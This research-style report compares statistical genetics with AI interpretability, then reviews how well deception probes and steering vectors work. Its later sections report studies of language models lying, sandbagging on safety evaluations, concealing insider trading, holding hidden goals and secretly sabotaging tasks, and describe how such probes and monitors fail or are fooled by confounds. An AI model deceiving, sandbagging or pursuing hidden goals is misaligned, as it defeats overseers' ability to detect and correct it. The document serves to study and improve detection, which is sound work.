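Researchers normally correct for ancestry, but small errors can remain, and studies of height in Europe showed how much these errors can distort results. From 2012 on, several groups reported that genetic variants that increase height were more common in northern than in southern Europe. The difference seemed too large for random drift to explain, so they concluded that natural selection had favoured height in the north. Most of these groups relied on effect estimates from GIANT, which had combined 79 studies with 253,288 participants.

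These groups knew about stratification and looked for independent support. The best check compares siblings, who share parents, so a difference in ancestry cannot explain why one is taller. The pattern seemed to hold in 1,761 sets of siblings from the Framingham Heart Study, in 6,307 people of Sardinian ancestry, and in a larger study of about 17,500 sibling pairs.

In 2019 two teams repeated the analyses with UK Biobank, a database of nearly 500,000 UK residents. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak et al., 2019) found that the evidence for selection was weak or absent. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier et al., 2019) reached the same conclusion, although some of that team had co-authored the earlier work. The second team tested whether variants with stronger evidence of an effect on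 height also showed more sign of recent selection. The p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁵ with GIANT's estimates and 0.077 with UK Biobank's.

GIANT's estimates turned out to be correlated with ancestry. The version of a variant that was more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to look as if it increased height. The supporting evidence was also flawed. A software error had left stratification in the large sibling dataset, and the signal disappeared in the corrected version released in November 2018. The Framingham and Sardinian analyses had re-estimated effects in new people, but for variants that GIANT had selected, so they were only partly independent.

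The two sets of height estimates were nevertheless very similar, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. They led to different conclusions because small biases add up when researchers sum over many variants. The difference between two populations in average polygenic score is:

difference = Σ 2 · bᵢ · Δfᵢ

Here *bᵢ* is the estimated effect of variant *i* per copy, and *Δfᵢ* is how much more common the counted version is in the north. Take 1,700 variants whose frequencies differ by 0.1 in one direction or the other, each with a true effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Without selection, drift makes the terms positive or negative at random, so they mostly cancel and leave a typical difference of about 0.16. Suppose stratification also shifts every estimate by 0.001 in favour of the version more common in the north. Each shift is only a twentieth of the true effect, but the shifts don't cancel,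 so they add 0.34 in total, about twice the typical difference from drift.

Berg and colleagues concluded that UK Biobank's main advantage was a sample with more uniform ancestry. Statistical correction was probably not the reason, because the signal was still missing when they reran the analysis of its British participants without any adjustment for ancestry. The errors came mostly from the many weaker associations, since scores built only from variants that had passed the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold gave broadly similar results with both datasets.

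### Exaggerated effects

The winner's curse also remained, because researchers still select variants by the strength of their results. If a real variant has a 7% chance of passing the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold in a given study, the estimate of its effect will be about 47% too large on average when it does pass. The estimate for a variant with a 99% chance of passing will hardly be exaggerated. A large GWAS therefore gives accurate estimates for its strongest variants and inflated ones for those that barely pass, which are often the newest discoveries. The association can be real in both cases.

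Researchers can re-estimate the effects in people whose data weren't used in the selection, or correct the estimates statistically. Yengo and colleagues made such a correction before comparing effects between ancestry groups.

### Which variant matters, and for whom

The correlation between neighbouring variants, called linkage disequilibrium, makes GWAS affordable but also makes it hard to tell which variant affects a trait, because its neighbours show an association too. Suppose two neighbours correlate at 0.95 and only one has an effect, with an expected signal eight standard errors from zero. The variant with no effect will show the stronger association about 10% of the time, or nearly 30% if the correlation is 0.99. Most loci contain many such neighbours. Replication in a similar population does not help much, because the same variants are correlated there too.

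These correlations and the frequencies of the variants differ between populations with different histories. The 12,111 height SNPs account for 40% of the variation in people of European ancestry but only about 10 to 20% in other groups. For schizophrenia, *Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications* reports that polygenic scores capture around 8% of the variation in liability among people of European ancestry, 6% among East Asians and 1.5% among African Americans.

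The underlying biology seems to differ much less than these figures suggest. Yengo and colleagues found that more than 85% of the height SNPs they detected in other groups were in strong linkage disequilibrium with a variant that was significant in Europeans. After correction for the winner's curse, the correlation of effect sizes between pairs of groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. Many SNPs in a score are only proxies for a nearby variant that affects the trait, and how well they track that variant can differ between populations.

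### From a variant to a mechanism

Even when researchers find the right variant, they may not know how it works. More than 80% of GWAS associations lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and many of these variants probably affect when and where a gene is active. That gene can be some distance away. Subirana-Granés and colleagues give the example of variants in the FTO gene that are associated with obesity. A researcher who assigned them to the nearest gene would choose FTO, but they influence another gene, IRX3, through long-range contacts in the DNA.

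Macular degeneration was an easier case. The signal led researchers to the gene for complement factor H, an immune protein, and to a single amino acid change that proved to be the cause. Such clear results are rare for polygenic traits. From the 287 schizophrenia loci, researchers could prioritise 120 genes, only seven of which had credible causal variants. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *The integrated landscape of causal genes and pathways in schizophrenia*, combined six prediction methods and narrowed more than 100 loci to six leading genes.

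Yengo and colleagues found that researchers can detect the biological pathways relevant to height with smaller samples than they need to identify the causal genes and variants.

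## Which parts of interpretability correspond to which parts of genetics?

In the simplest version of the comparison, probing corresponds to a candidate-gene study and training an SAE corresponds to a GWAS, because a researcher chooses a concept in advance when training a probe but not when training an SAE. Geneticists often call a GWAS "hypothesis-free", as in *Genetic Predisposition to Persistent Human Papillomavirus-Infection and Virus-Induced Cancers*, which encourages this reading. If this version were right, the failure of candidate-gene studies would be a strong reason to distrust probes.

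In both candidate-gene studies and genome-wide association studies (GWAS), researchers name the trait before they start. Bush and Moore (2012), in *Chapter 11* of a collection on bioinformatics, advise anyone planning a genetic study to first define the trait precisely. The two kinds of study differ in whether researchers also guess where in the genome the relevant variants lie, which they don't do in a GWAS. Targeted and exploratory interpretability differ in whether the researcher names the concept, which corresponds to the trait. The record of candidate-gene studies is therefore good evidence about the risk of guessing a location, but much weaker evidence about the risk of naming a concept.

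### The closest match to a GWAS

Testing every latent in an SAE's dictionary against a labelled behaviour is the closest equivalent to a GWAS. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) did something like this with Pythia-70M, a small open model, and an SAE with 32,768 latents. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. The sentences correspond to a GWAS's participants, the labels to the trait and the latents to the variants.

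The scan covered only the 512 latents with the highest average activity, or 1.6% of the dictionary, because Enkhbayar's statistical method needed more sentences than latents. He notes that this may exclude rare but important latents. That would be a serious gap in a search for latents related to deception, which most texts would not activate.

The same design works on any long list of measurable items. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *From Genes to Tokens*, applied it to literary style, with words in place of genes and authorship in place of the trait. They split 75 books in each of three languages into chunks of 10,000 words, ran a separate logistic regression for each of the 5,000 most common words, and applied the Bonferroni correction. For H. G. Wells they found 221 significant words, including "empire" and "tremendous". But the study included only three books per author, and the regressions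 did not adjust for genre or period, which Pronin and Kazartsev leave to future work. "Empire" may therefore reflect the subjects of those three books rather than Wells's style. A strict significance threshold does not correct for this kind of confounding, just as it does not correct for ancestry in genetics.

### Training an SAE resembles mapping the markers

Before geneticists could run efficient genome-wide studies, they needed to know which variants exist and which are inherited together. The International HapMap Project, founded in 2002, measured over a million SNPs in 270 people from four populations. *Perspectives on Human Genetic Variation from the HapMap Project* (McVean, Spencer and Chaix, 2005) describes the project's main purpose as making later association studies easier to design. The map did not link any variant to a disease. An SAE likewise gives researchers a list of components,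 which they can test against whatever behaviour interests them.

The list of genetic markers and the list of SAE latents both depend on the sample used to produce them. Bush and Moore warn that markers chosen to represent their neighbours in one population may not work well in another. Similarly, SAEs trained on general text often lack a good latent for refusal.

Researchers sometimes read through an SAE's latents without any labelled behaviour in mind. Geneticists did something similar when they searched the HapMap data for regions with unusual patterns and then asked what had caused them. This search is a closer precedent for unlabelled exploration than a GWAS is, and its results were much less clear. Some well-understood genes stood out, including the lactase gene, which lets adults digest milk, but other genes of known importance did not stand out on the same measures. McVean and colleagues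 also checked 19 genes that earlier studies had identified as targets of natural selection. Twelve looked unusual in at least one population. However, 17 of the 114 tests gave an unusual result, when about 11 should have done so by chance.

### A probe resembles a polygenic score

Suppose a polygenic score gives three variants weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Someone with 2, 0 and 1 copies scores:

0.2 · 2 + 0.1 · 0 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.3

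A linear probe does the same with the numbers in an activation, which is how the toy probe described earlier gave (3, 1, 0) a weighted sum of 5. In both cases, the data determine all the weights, and the researcher doesn't guess which variant or coordinate matters. The researcher judges the result by how well it predicts new cases.

Researchers in the two fields also choose the weights in similar ways. A difference-of-means direction sets the weight of each coordinate separately, much as a simple polygenic score takes its weights from a separate regression for each variant. Training a probe sets all the weights together, so it can account for correlations between coordinates. *Polygenic risk scores in neurological disorders* describes newer genetic methods that similarly account for correlations between neighbouring variants.

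Polygenic scores also suggest how a probe is likely to go wrong. Many of the variants in a score are only proxies, so the score predicts less well in other populations. According to the same review, scores developed in people of European ancestry were 1.6 to 4.5 times less accurate in other groups. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, attributed 70 to 80% of the loss in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index, to differences in how common the variants are and how they correlate. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* that accuracy also varies along a continuum of ancestry. By analogy, we should expect a deception probe to lose accuracy on text that differs from its training data. We should still expect its signal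 in the training data to be real, unlike a false candidate gene's association with a trait.

### The closest match to a candidate gene

In a candidate-gene study, researchers chose both the trait and the location. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a claim that one chosen neuron, direction or attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) carries a particular concept. A researcher who searches an SAE's latent descriptions for "deception" and tests only the latent that comes up has also picked a candidate on plausibility, even though the SAE learned its dictionary without labels. In *AXBENCH*, latents chosen by their descriptions did much worse than latents chosen by scanning the same dictionary with labelled examples.

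Some candidates are better than others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, recommends looking for components whose function follows from the task the model learned, such as induction heads. When a token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head helps the model predict that whatever followed it last time will follow again. This is directly useful for predicting text, and researchers didn't derive it from an abstract human concept. In this respect, the case for induction heads is more like the case for APOE than for 5-HTTLPR. The case for a single "deception head" would be weaker, because it is not obvious that predicting text requires one.

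| Interpretability | Genetics | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one neuron, head, direction or latent chosen for its plausibility | Candidate-gene study | The researcher names both the concept and the location |
| Testing all latents against a labelled behaviour | GWAS | The researcher names the behaviour but not the location |
| Training an SAE | Mapping the markers (HapMap) | The result is a list of units that others can test, with no trait attached |
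| Reading latents with no behaviour in mind | Searching the map for unusual regions | The researcher interprets whatever stands out |
| Linear probe | Polygenic score | Many small contributions are summed to predict a named outcome |
| Latents that tend to be active together | Linkage disequilibrium | An association with one produces an association with the other |
| Length or topic of the text | Ancestry | It can vary along with the label and produce a false association |

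### Differences that change the lesson

The most obvious difference is how easy it is to get more samples. *The genetic architecture of fibromyalgia across 2.5 million individuals* needed data from 2.5 million people, while an interpretability researcher can often get more data by running the model on more text. In a scan of 32,768 latents, the Bonferroni threshold is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and about 3,200 independent texts give an 80% chance of detecting a latent whose correlation with the label is 0.1. Even if only 1 in 1,000 latents has a real association, a significant result from such a scan has a 99.8% chance of being real.

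Statistical power is therefore seldom the limit, and with abundant data the main danger is confounding rather than chance. With a million texts, the same scan would probably detect a latent that explains only 0.003% of the variation in the label, about as much as an average height-associated genetic variant explains of the variation in height. Almost any slight difference in topic or length between the two sets of texts would then produce significant latents. Data can still be scarce in some cases. Thousands of prompts written from the same few templates don't count as thousands of independent samples, and genuine examples of a model pursuing a hidden objective may be very rare.

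Interpretability researchers can also intervene on a model immediately, by removing a latent's contribution and running the same text again. Geneticists can't rewrite a participant's DNA to see whether that person grows taller. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the ability to intervene as an advantage over other sciences, along with full access to the system and the ability to build comparison networks that lack the mechanism being studied.

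Interpretability needs this advantage because a correlation inside a model is weaker evidence than a correlation in a GWAS. People's DNA is fixed before they develop depression, so depression can't have changed it. Once researchers have controlled for ancestry, an association is usually caused by the variant or one near it. But a model computes its activations from the prompt, so a latent and a behaviour can be correlated just because both respond to the same words.

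Another difference is that latents are learned. A SNP exists whether or not anyone studies it, and two laboratories can test the same one. A second SAE trained on the same model may have a different dictionary, which makes it hard to apply the geneticists' rule that a replication must involve the same variant. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the gene a "natural abstraction", though one with many corner cases. In interpretability, he says, an SAE captures only part of the model's computation, and the description that researchers attach to a latent may be wrong even when the latent is real.

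The contrast is only partial, since geneticists' choice of markers also depends on their methods. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Tag SNPs Derived from HapMap* reports that different algorithms for choosing representative SNPs gave different results. But geneticists can check any such choice against the DNA itself, while there is no list of a language model's true features to check against.

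Finally, interpretability researchers often study only one model. Even if they run a million texts through it, their sample of models is still one. Trott points out that the field has no agreed idea of what a representative sample of language models would be. He examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably. A claim that such heads exist would therefore generalize across these models better than a claim about where they are. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) suggests that even models with the same design, trained on the same text in the same order, may develop different mechanisms for the same ability. This matters less to a developer who only wants to monitor one model, but it becomes relevant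 again when a new version replaces that model.

### Who has made these comparisons

Enkhbayar compares interpretability with genomics to argue that researchers who examine thousands of latents should correct for multiple testing by controlling the false discovery rate, as geneticists do. His warning applies to scans of SAE latents, so it gives little reason to trust SAEs more than probes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws on neuroscience and psychology. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently responsive brain regions because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper also cites psychology's replication crisis and the reforms that followed, such as preregistration and larger samples. It argues that researchers should treat explanations of a model as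 statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and meaningful controls. Its criticism covers probes, SAEs and causal methods, and is not limited to multiple testing. Several incompatible explanations can fit a model's behaviour equally well, and a stricter statistical threshold won't show which is right. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

McGrath uses "hypothesis-free" differently from geneticists, mainly to mean a person tinkering with a model to see what structure it has. He favours SAEs for much the same reason, but says that every such method comes with a hypothesis, and that SAEs come with a fairly strong one, that features are directions. His colleague Dan Balsam says unsupervised methods generate hypotheses, which implies that someone still has to test what they find.

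*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* compares making AI safe through detailed study of its mechanisms to curing diseases by understanding every gene. The alternative is to try treatments and learn from what works. This comparison gives a reason to doubt both targeted and exploratory searches for internal components. None of the comparisons in this section supports the claim that probes will fail because candidate genes did.

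### The argument, premise by premise

Someone could still argue from genetics that exploratory search will find safety-relevant structure more reliably than targeted search. The argument would need six premises:

1. **Most candidate-gene findings were wrong.** The evidence for this is strong, as the large retests showed. According to *Major Depressive Disorder*, a US expert panel recommended that researchers abandon the approach for psychiatric and behavioural traits.

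2. **They were wrong because researchers guessed where to look.** This is only partly true, because overestimated effects, small samples and selective reporting also contributed. Geneticists changed their coverage, thresholds, sample sizes and reporting at roughly the same time, so the success of GWAS does not show that wider coverage would have been enough.

3. **Targeted interpretability relies on equally poor guesses.** This needs evidence. To show that the prior is as low for models as it was for candidate genes, researchers would need to know how often a plausible head, latent or direction passes an independent test. The premise doesn't apply to the coordinates of a probe, because the researcher doesn't guess them, although a probe can still learn the wrong concept.

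4. **Models spread behaviours over many weak components.** This also needs evidence, probably for each behaviour separately. Traits themselves differ: *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* contrasts height, which is highly polygenic, with cholesterol levels, which depend more on a few genes with large effects. If one strong direction controls a behaviour, a good guess could find it. If thousands of weak ones do, claims about single components will mostly fail, but a probe that combines them could still work.

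5. **Exploratory methods have the strengths of a GWAS.** This needs evidence on whether SAEs cover most of what a model represents, whether the same latents recur, and whether researchers apply strict thresholds and replicate their results. An SAE provides none of these merely because it learns without labels.

6. **False positives matter more than omissions.** This is partly a judgement about costs. *The Contribution of Genetic Modifiers to Ovarian Cancer Risk* describes GWAS as having few false positives but many false negatives. A geneticist can miss one of several thousand height variants at little cost. An auditor who misses the only sign of a hidden objective may approve a dangerous model, so a lenient first scan followed by careful tests may be better than a single strict threshold.

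The first two premises justify caution about any single component, including an SAE latent, that someone chose because it seemed plausible. Only evidence from AI models can establish the next three. Peng and colleagues base their case on such evidence in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025). They recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has named, and other methods for detecting or changing concepts that researchers already know.

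## How reliable are probes and steering vectors built for a chosen concept?

If a linear probe resembles a polygenic score, it should work well on data like its training data and lose accuracy elsewhere. Researchers have tested deception probes on enough kinds of lies to check this. Most probes built up to mid-2026 did lose accuracy, and some ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers. In October 2026, probes trained on much more varied data performed far better.

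### From false statements to deception

Early work was on truth rather than deception. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such classifiers could fail on simple negations, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026).

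A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose one number in an activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a second number equals the first for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may weight the two equally, because they are identical in its training data. The two numbers then cancel on negated statements, so the probe scores every one of them zero. Later researchers trained on both kinds of statement to avoid this.

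In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. They placed simple facts after one of two instructions, which told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The response was the same after both instructions, for example "The blue whale is the...", and they left out its last five tokens so that the text did not show whether the sentence would end truthfully. They then trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to tell which instruction the model had been given. They scored a new response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens.

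Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on responses in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (known as sandbagging), or played a character with a reason to lie. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger it, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. AUROC is the ranking score that *AXBENCH* used, where 0.5 is guesswork.

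In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens but applied it to the average score for each response. When they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

If lies are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than this correction. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe with a 73.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 73 of the lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. A 96% detection rate would raise that to about 9%. Natarajan and colleagues describe follow-up work in which these probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play, so the real false-alarm rate could also be higher than 1%.

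### Tests on other kinds of lies

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of lies by open models in six kinds of situation. It reported that existing detectors were near chance in many of them. Moustafa and colleagues used four of these situations to test new probes, which they trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest chatbot answers. Their standard linear probe had these AUROCs on Mistral Small 3.1, an open model:

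| Kind of lie | Probe 20% of the way through the layers | Probe 66% of the way through | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

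The probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison is not exact. The comparison still suggests that the activations contained enough information to separate most of the lies from honest answers.

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe gives the honest answer the higher deception score 87% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The result could also occur if the probe had learned to detect rule-breaking rather than deception. Such a probe would give these denials a low score because safety training encourages models not to share hazardous knowledge.

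Some of the low scores may reflect bad labels. Cooney and colleagues checked the multiple-choice set for Llama 3.3 70B with an automated reviewer, which disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. They also note that a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender may have no belief about it, in which case the denial is not a lie.

They therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model, which believed the user was female, chose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to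 rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two.

Cooney and colleagues also built a follow-up probe, which reads the model's activation as it answers "did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When they put the gender secret into the prompt instead of training it into the model, the follow-up probe scored 0.85 and the Apollo probe 0.5. The Apollo probe therefore failed on this kind of lie in general, while the follow-up probe performed poorly only when the behaviour came from training.

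Lies that nobody requested may be even harder to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating truthful answers from lies told under instructions to deceive, but 0.53 to 0.72 when the lies were spontaneous. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses from the larger model were spontaneous, so an overall score would have hidden most of this difference.

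Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why probes transfer badly. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B playing characters with a reason to lie, then tested it on other kinds of deception. It scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under direct questioning, 0.706 when the model concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each of these tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

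The role-playing data could have supported a much better probe. Yoo and Skapars broke the activations into 100 principal components and searched for the ones that transferred best. A probe trained on the same role-playing labels, using only about 15 of these components, scored 0.929 on the insider-trading reports. The search used labels from the test domain, so it isn't a method for detecting unfamiliar lies. But it shows that several directions fit the training labels, as in the toy example at the start of this report, and that the ordinary probe learned one that did not transfer.

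### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

One common reason is that the labels correlate with the format of the examples. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models acting as normal assistants and false answers from the same models playing characters such as flat-earthers. The Apollo probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer followed a prompt that described a character, so a probe could do well by recognising such prompts. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.438. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

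These scores depend partly on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Someone who thinks acting isn't lying would count some of the probes' errors as correct.

A test with arithmetic mostly avoids this dispute. The researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, such as "(13)", broke this rule, while the wrong answer, such as "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate a true answer that broke an instruction as the dishonest one. The exception did well on this test, but its scores were reversed on others.

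Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples with instructions to give a false answer. It scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt. It also scored perfectly on the arithmetic test and two similar tests, but this is less impressive because they had designed its training data to remove those confounds. Other confounds probably remain. On another model, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 on answers that shared a character prompt.

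A probe can also find information in the activations that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Only an intervention can reveal whether the model uses it.

### Control tasks and what followed them

A sufficiently powerful probe can learn a task itself, even if the model has never represented the answer. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang (2019), cited by Yoo and Skapars, argued that high probe accuracy is not enough to show that a model represents a property. They proposed control tasks, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise.

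Suppose a dataset contains 500 statements, each of which appears in ten conversations. Researchers toss a coin once for each statement and give all ten appearances the same label, heads or tails. They train a probe on eight of the appearances and test it on the other two. The model has no information about the coin tosses, so the probe can beat 50% only by recognising statements and remembering their labels. The results might look like this:

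| Probe | Accuracy on deception | Accuracy on coin tosses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Small neural network | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

The neural network probe is slightly better at detecting deception, but its result is weaker evidence that the model represents deception, because it does almost as well on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the meaningless ones.

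A control task doesn't reveal confounds. A linear probe that relied on the length of the answers could score the same 90% and 60%, because length is unrelated to the coin tosses. Linear probes can memorise too. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 training examples, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep probes simple. Two models can produce identical outputs even when one's final activations are a stretched, rotated or shifted version of the other's. A type of probe should find the same properties in both. Lee and Kondor prove that, among types with a limited number of parameters, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this condition. Linear probes are the simplest useful case. On a grammatical agreement task, a simple second-degree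 probe beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points of AUROC, so a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

More recent tests of deception probes often try to rule out a specific rival explanation instead of using random labels. The arithmetic test makes truth and obedience conflict. An even stricter test uses the same text for a lie and an honest answer, so the two differ only in the model's internal state.

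### More varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues used such a test in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having one of those goals, so the denial was a lie for one model and true for the other. No probe, however powerful, could have distinguished the lie from the true denial using the text alone. Their best probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false-alarm rate.

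Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained the probe mainly on a different kind of falsehood, in which the model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. The training set had 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples and controls for length. Many conversations ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and "Yes" was a true answer in some and a false one in others, so the probe could not rely on the word alone. They also used larger probes than most earlier researchers, including a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) that reads many tokens at six layers.

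Both changes may have mattered. More training data improved the detection of sabotage. But when Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied data and kept it linear, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring only the agents' actions. But the agents' instructions, which the monitor could not see, included the harmful task and could have influenced the activations. The comparison included earlier, harmless steps by the same agents, so the probe could not succeed only by detecting the instruction. Most of the training conversations were artificial, and nobody has shown that the result holds for sabotage an agent starts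 by itself.

### Steering vectors often have the opposite effect

Studies of steering usually measure how much the vector changes the difference between two answers' logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates probabilities. If steering is meant to promote one answer but reduces its lead over the other from 1.0 to 0.4, it has had the opposite of the intended effect, even though the model still gives that answer.

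*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on two chat models. The sets covered behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to accept correction. For several behaviours, the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 similar sets on Llama 2 7B and found the same reversal on about a third of inputs overall, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

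A positive average can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite effect. If steering raises the wanted answer's lead by 1.5 on two-thirds of inputs and lowers it by 0.6 on the rest, the average effect is still +0.8.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the wanted answer was A or B, and "Yes" or "No", before they calculated the vectors, but the vectors still worked better for some letters and words than for others. Which letter worked better depended on the behaviour.

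Braun and colleagues also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best, but the vectors they produced for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). A vector that works is therefore not necessarily the only direction for a behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the individual pairs of examples differed in a consistent direction. Braun (2026) suggests in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours.

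Comparing a steering vector with a random one may also be too easy a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for simple word tasks with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had a larger effect than a random one (0.54 versus 0.18), but three other non-random vectors had even larger effects (0.61 to 0.67).

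A good probe also doesn't necessarily make a good steering vector. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave the best direction for detecting deception in Llama 3.1 8B, while a difference of means was better for steering. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.

### What probes are already good for

Probes take very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. One probe that Bajwa and Poesio describe, for detecting high-stakes conversations, performed comparably to language models trained for the task while using up to a million times less computation. Researchers can also measure a probe's errors directly against labels, which is how they found most of the failures above.

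*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Google developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were a cost-effective safeguard, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Training on long inputs helped but cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Google did not fully solve the problems of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and conversations with several turns. Detecting harmful requests is also easier than detecting lies, because the evidence of a harmful request is usually in the text.

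How reliable a probe must be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a lie detector as one of several auditing tools and relying on it to show with high confidence that a model has no hidden goal. A probe that detects general misbehaviour rather than lying could still be useful to an auditor who investigates each alarm. To rule out a hidden goal, a developer would need to know how often the probe misses real ones, but there are no known highly capable misaligned models on which to measure this.

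### Does the model have the same concept?

A researcher who trains one deception probe assumes that the model represents different kinds of deception in a similar way. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Training with the standard Apollo instructions gave an AUROC of 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.374 when it contradicted known facts under pressure. Training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the 0.374 to 0.697.

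Moustafa and colleagues conclude that developers should match probes to specific kinds of deception. The improvement they report is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they chose the best of many probes for each test after seeing the results. Choosing this way inflates the score, as the winner's curse does in genetics. But they also found that a probe trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best on any of their four tests.

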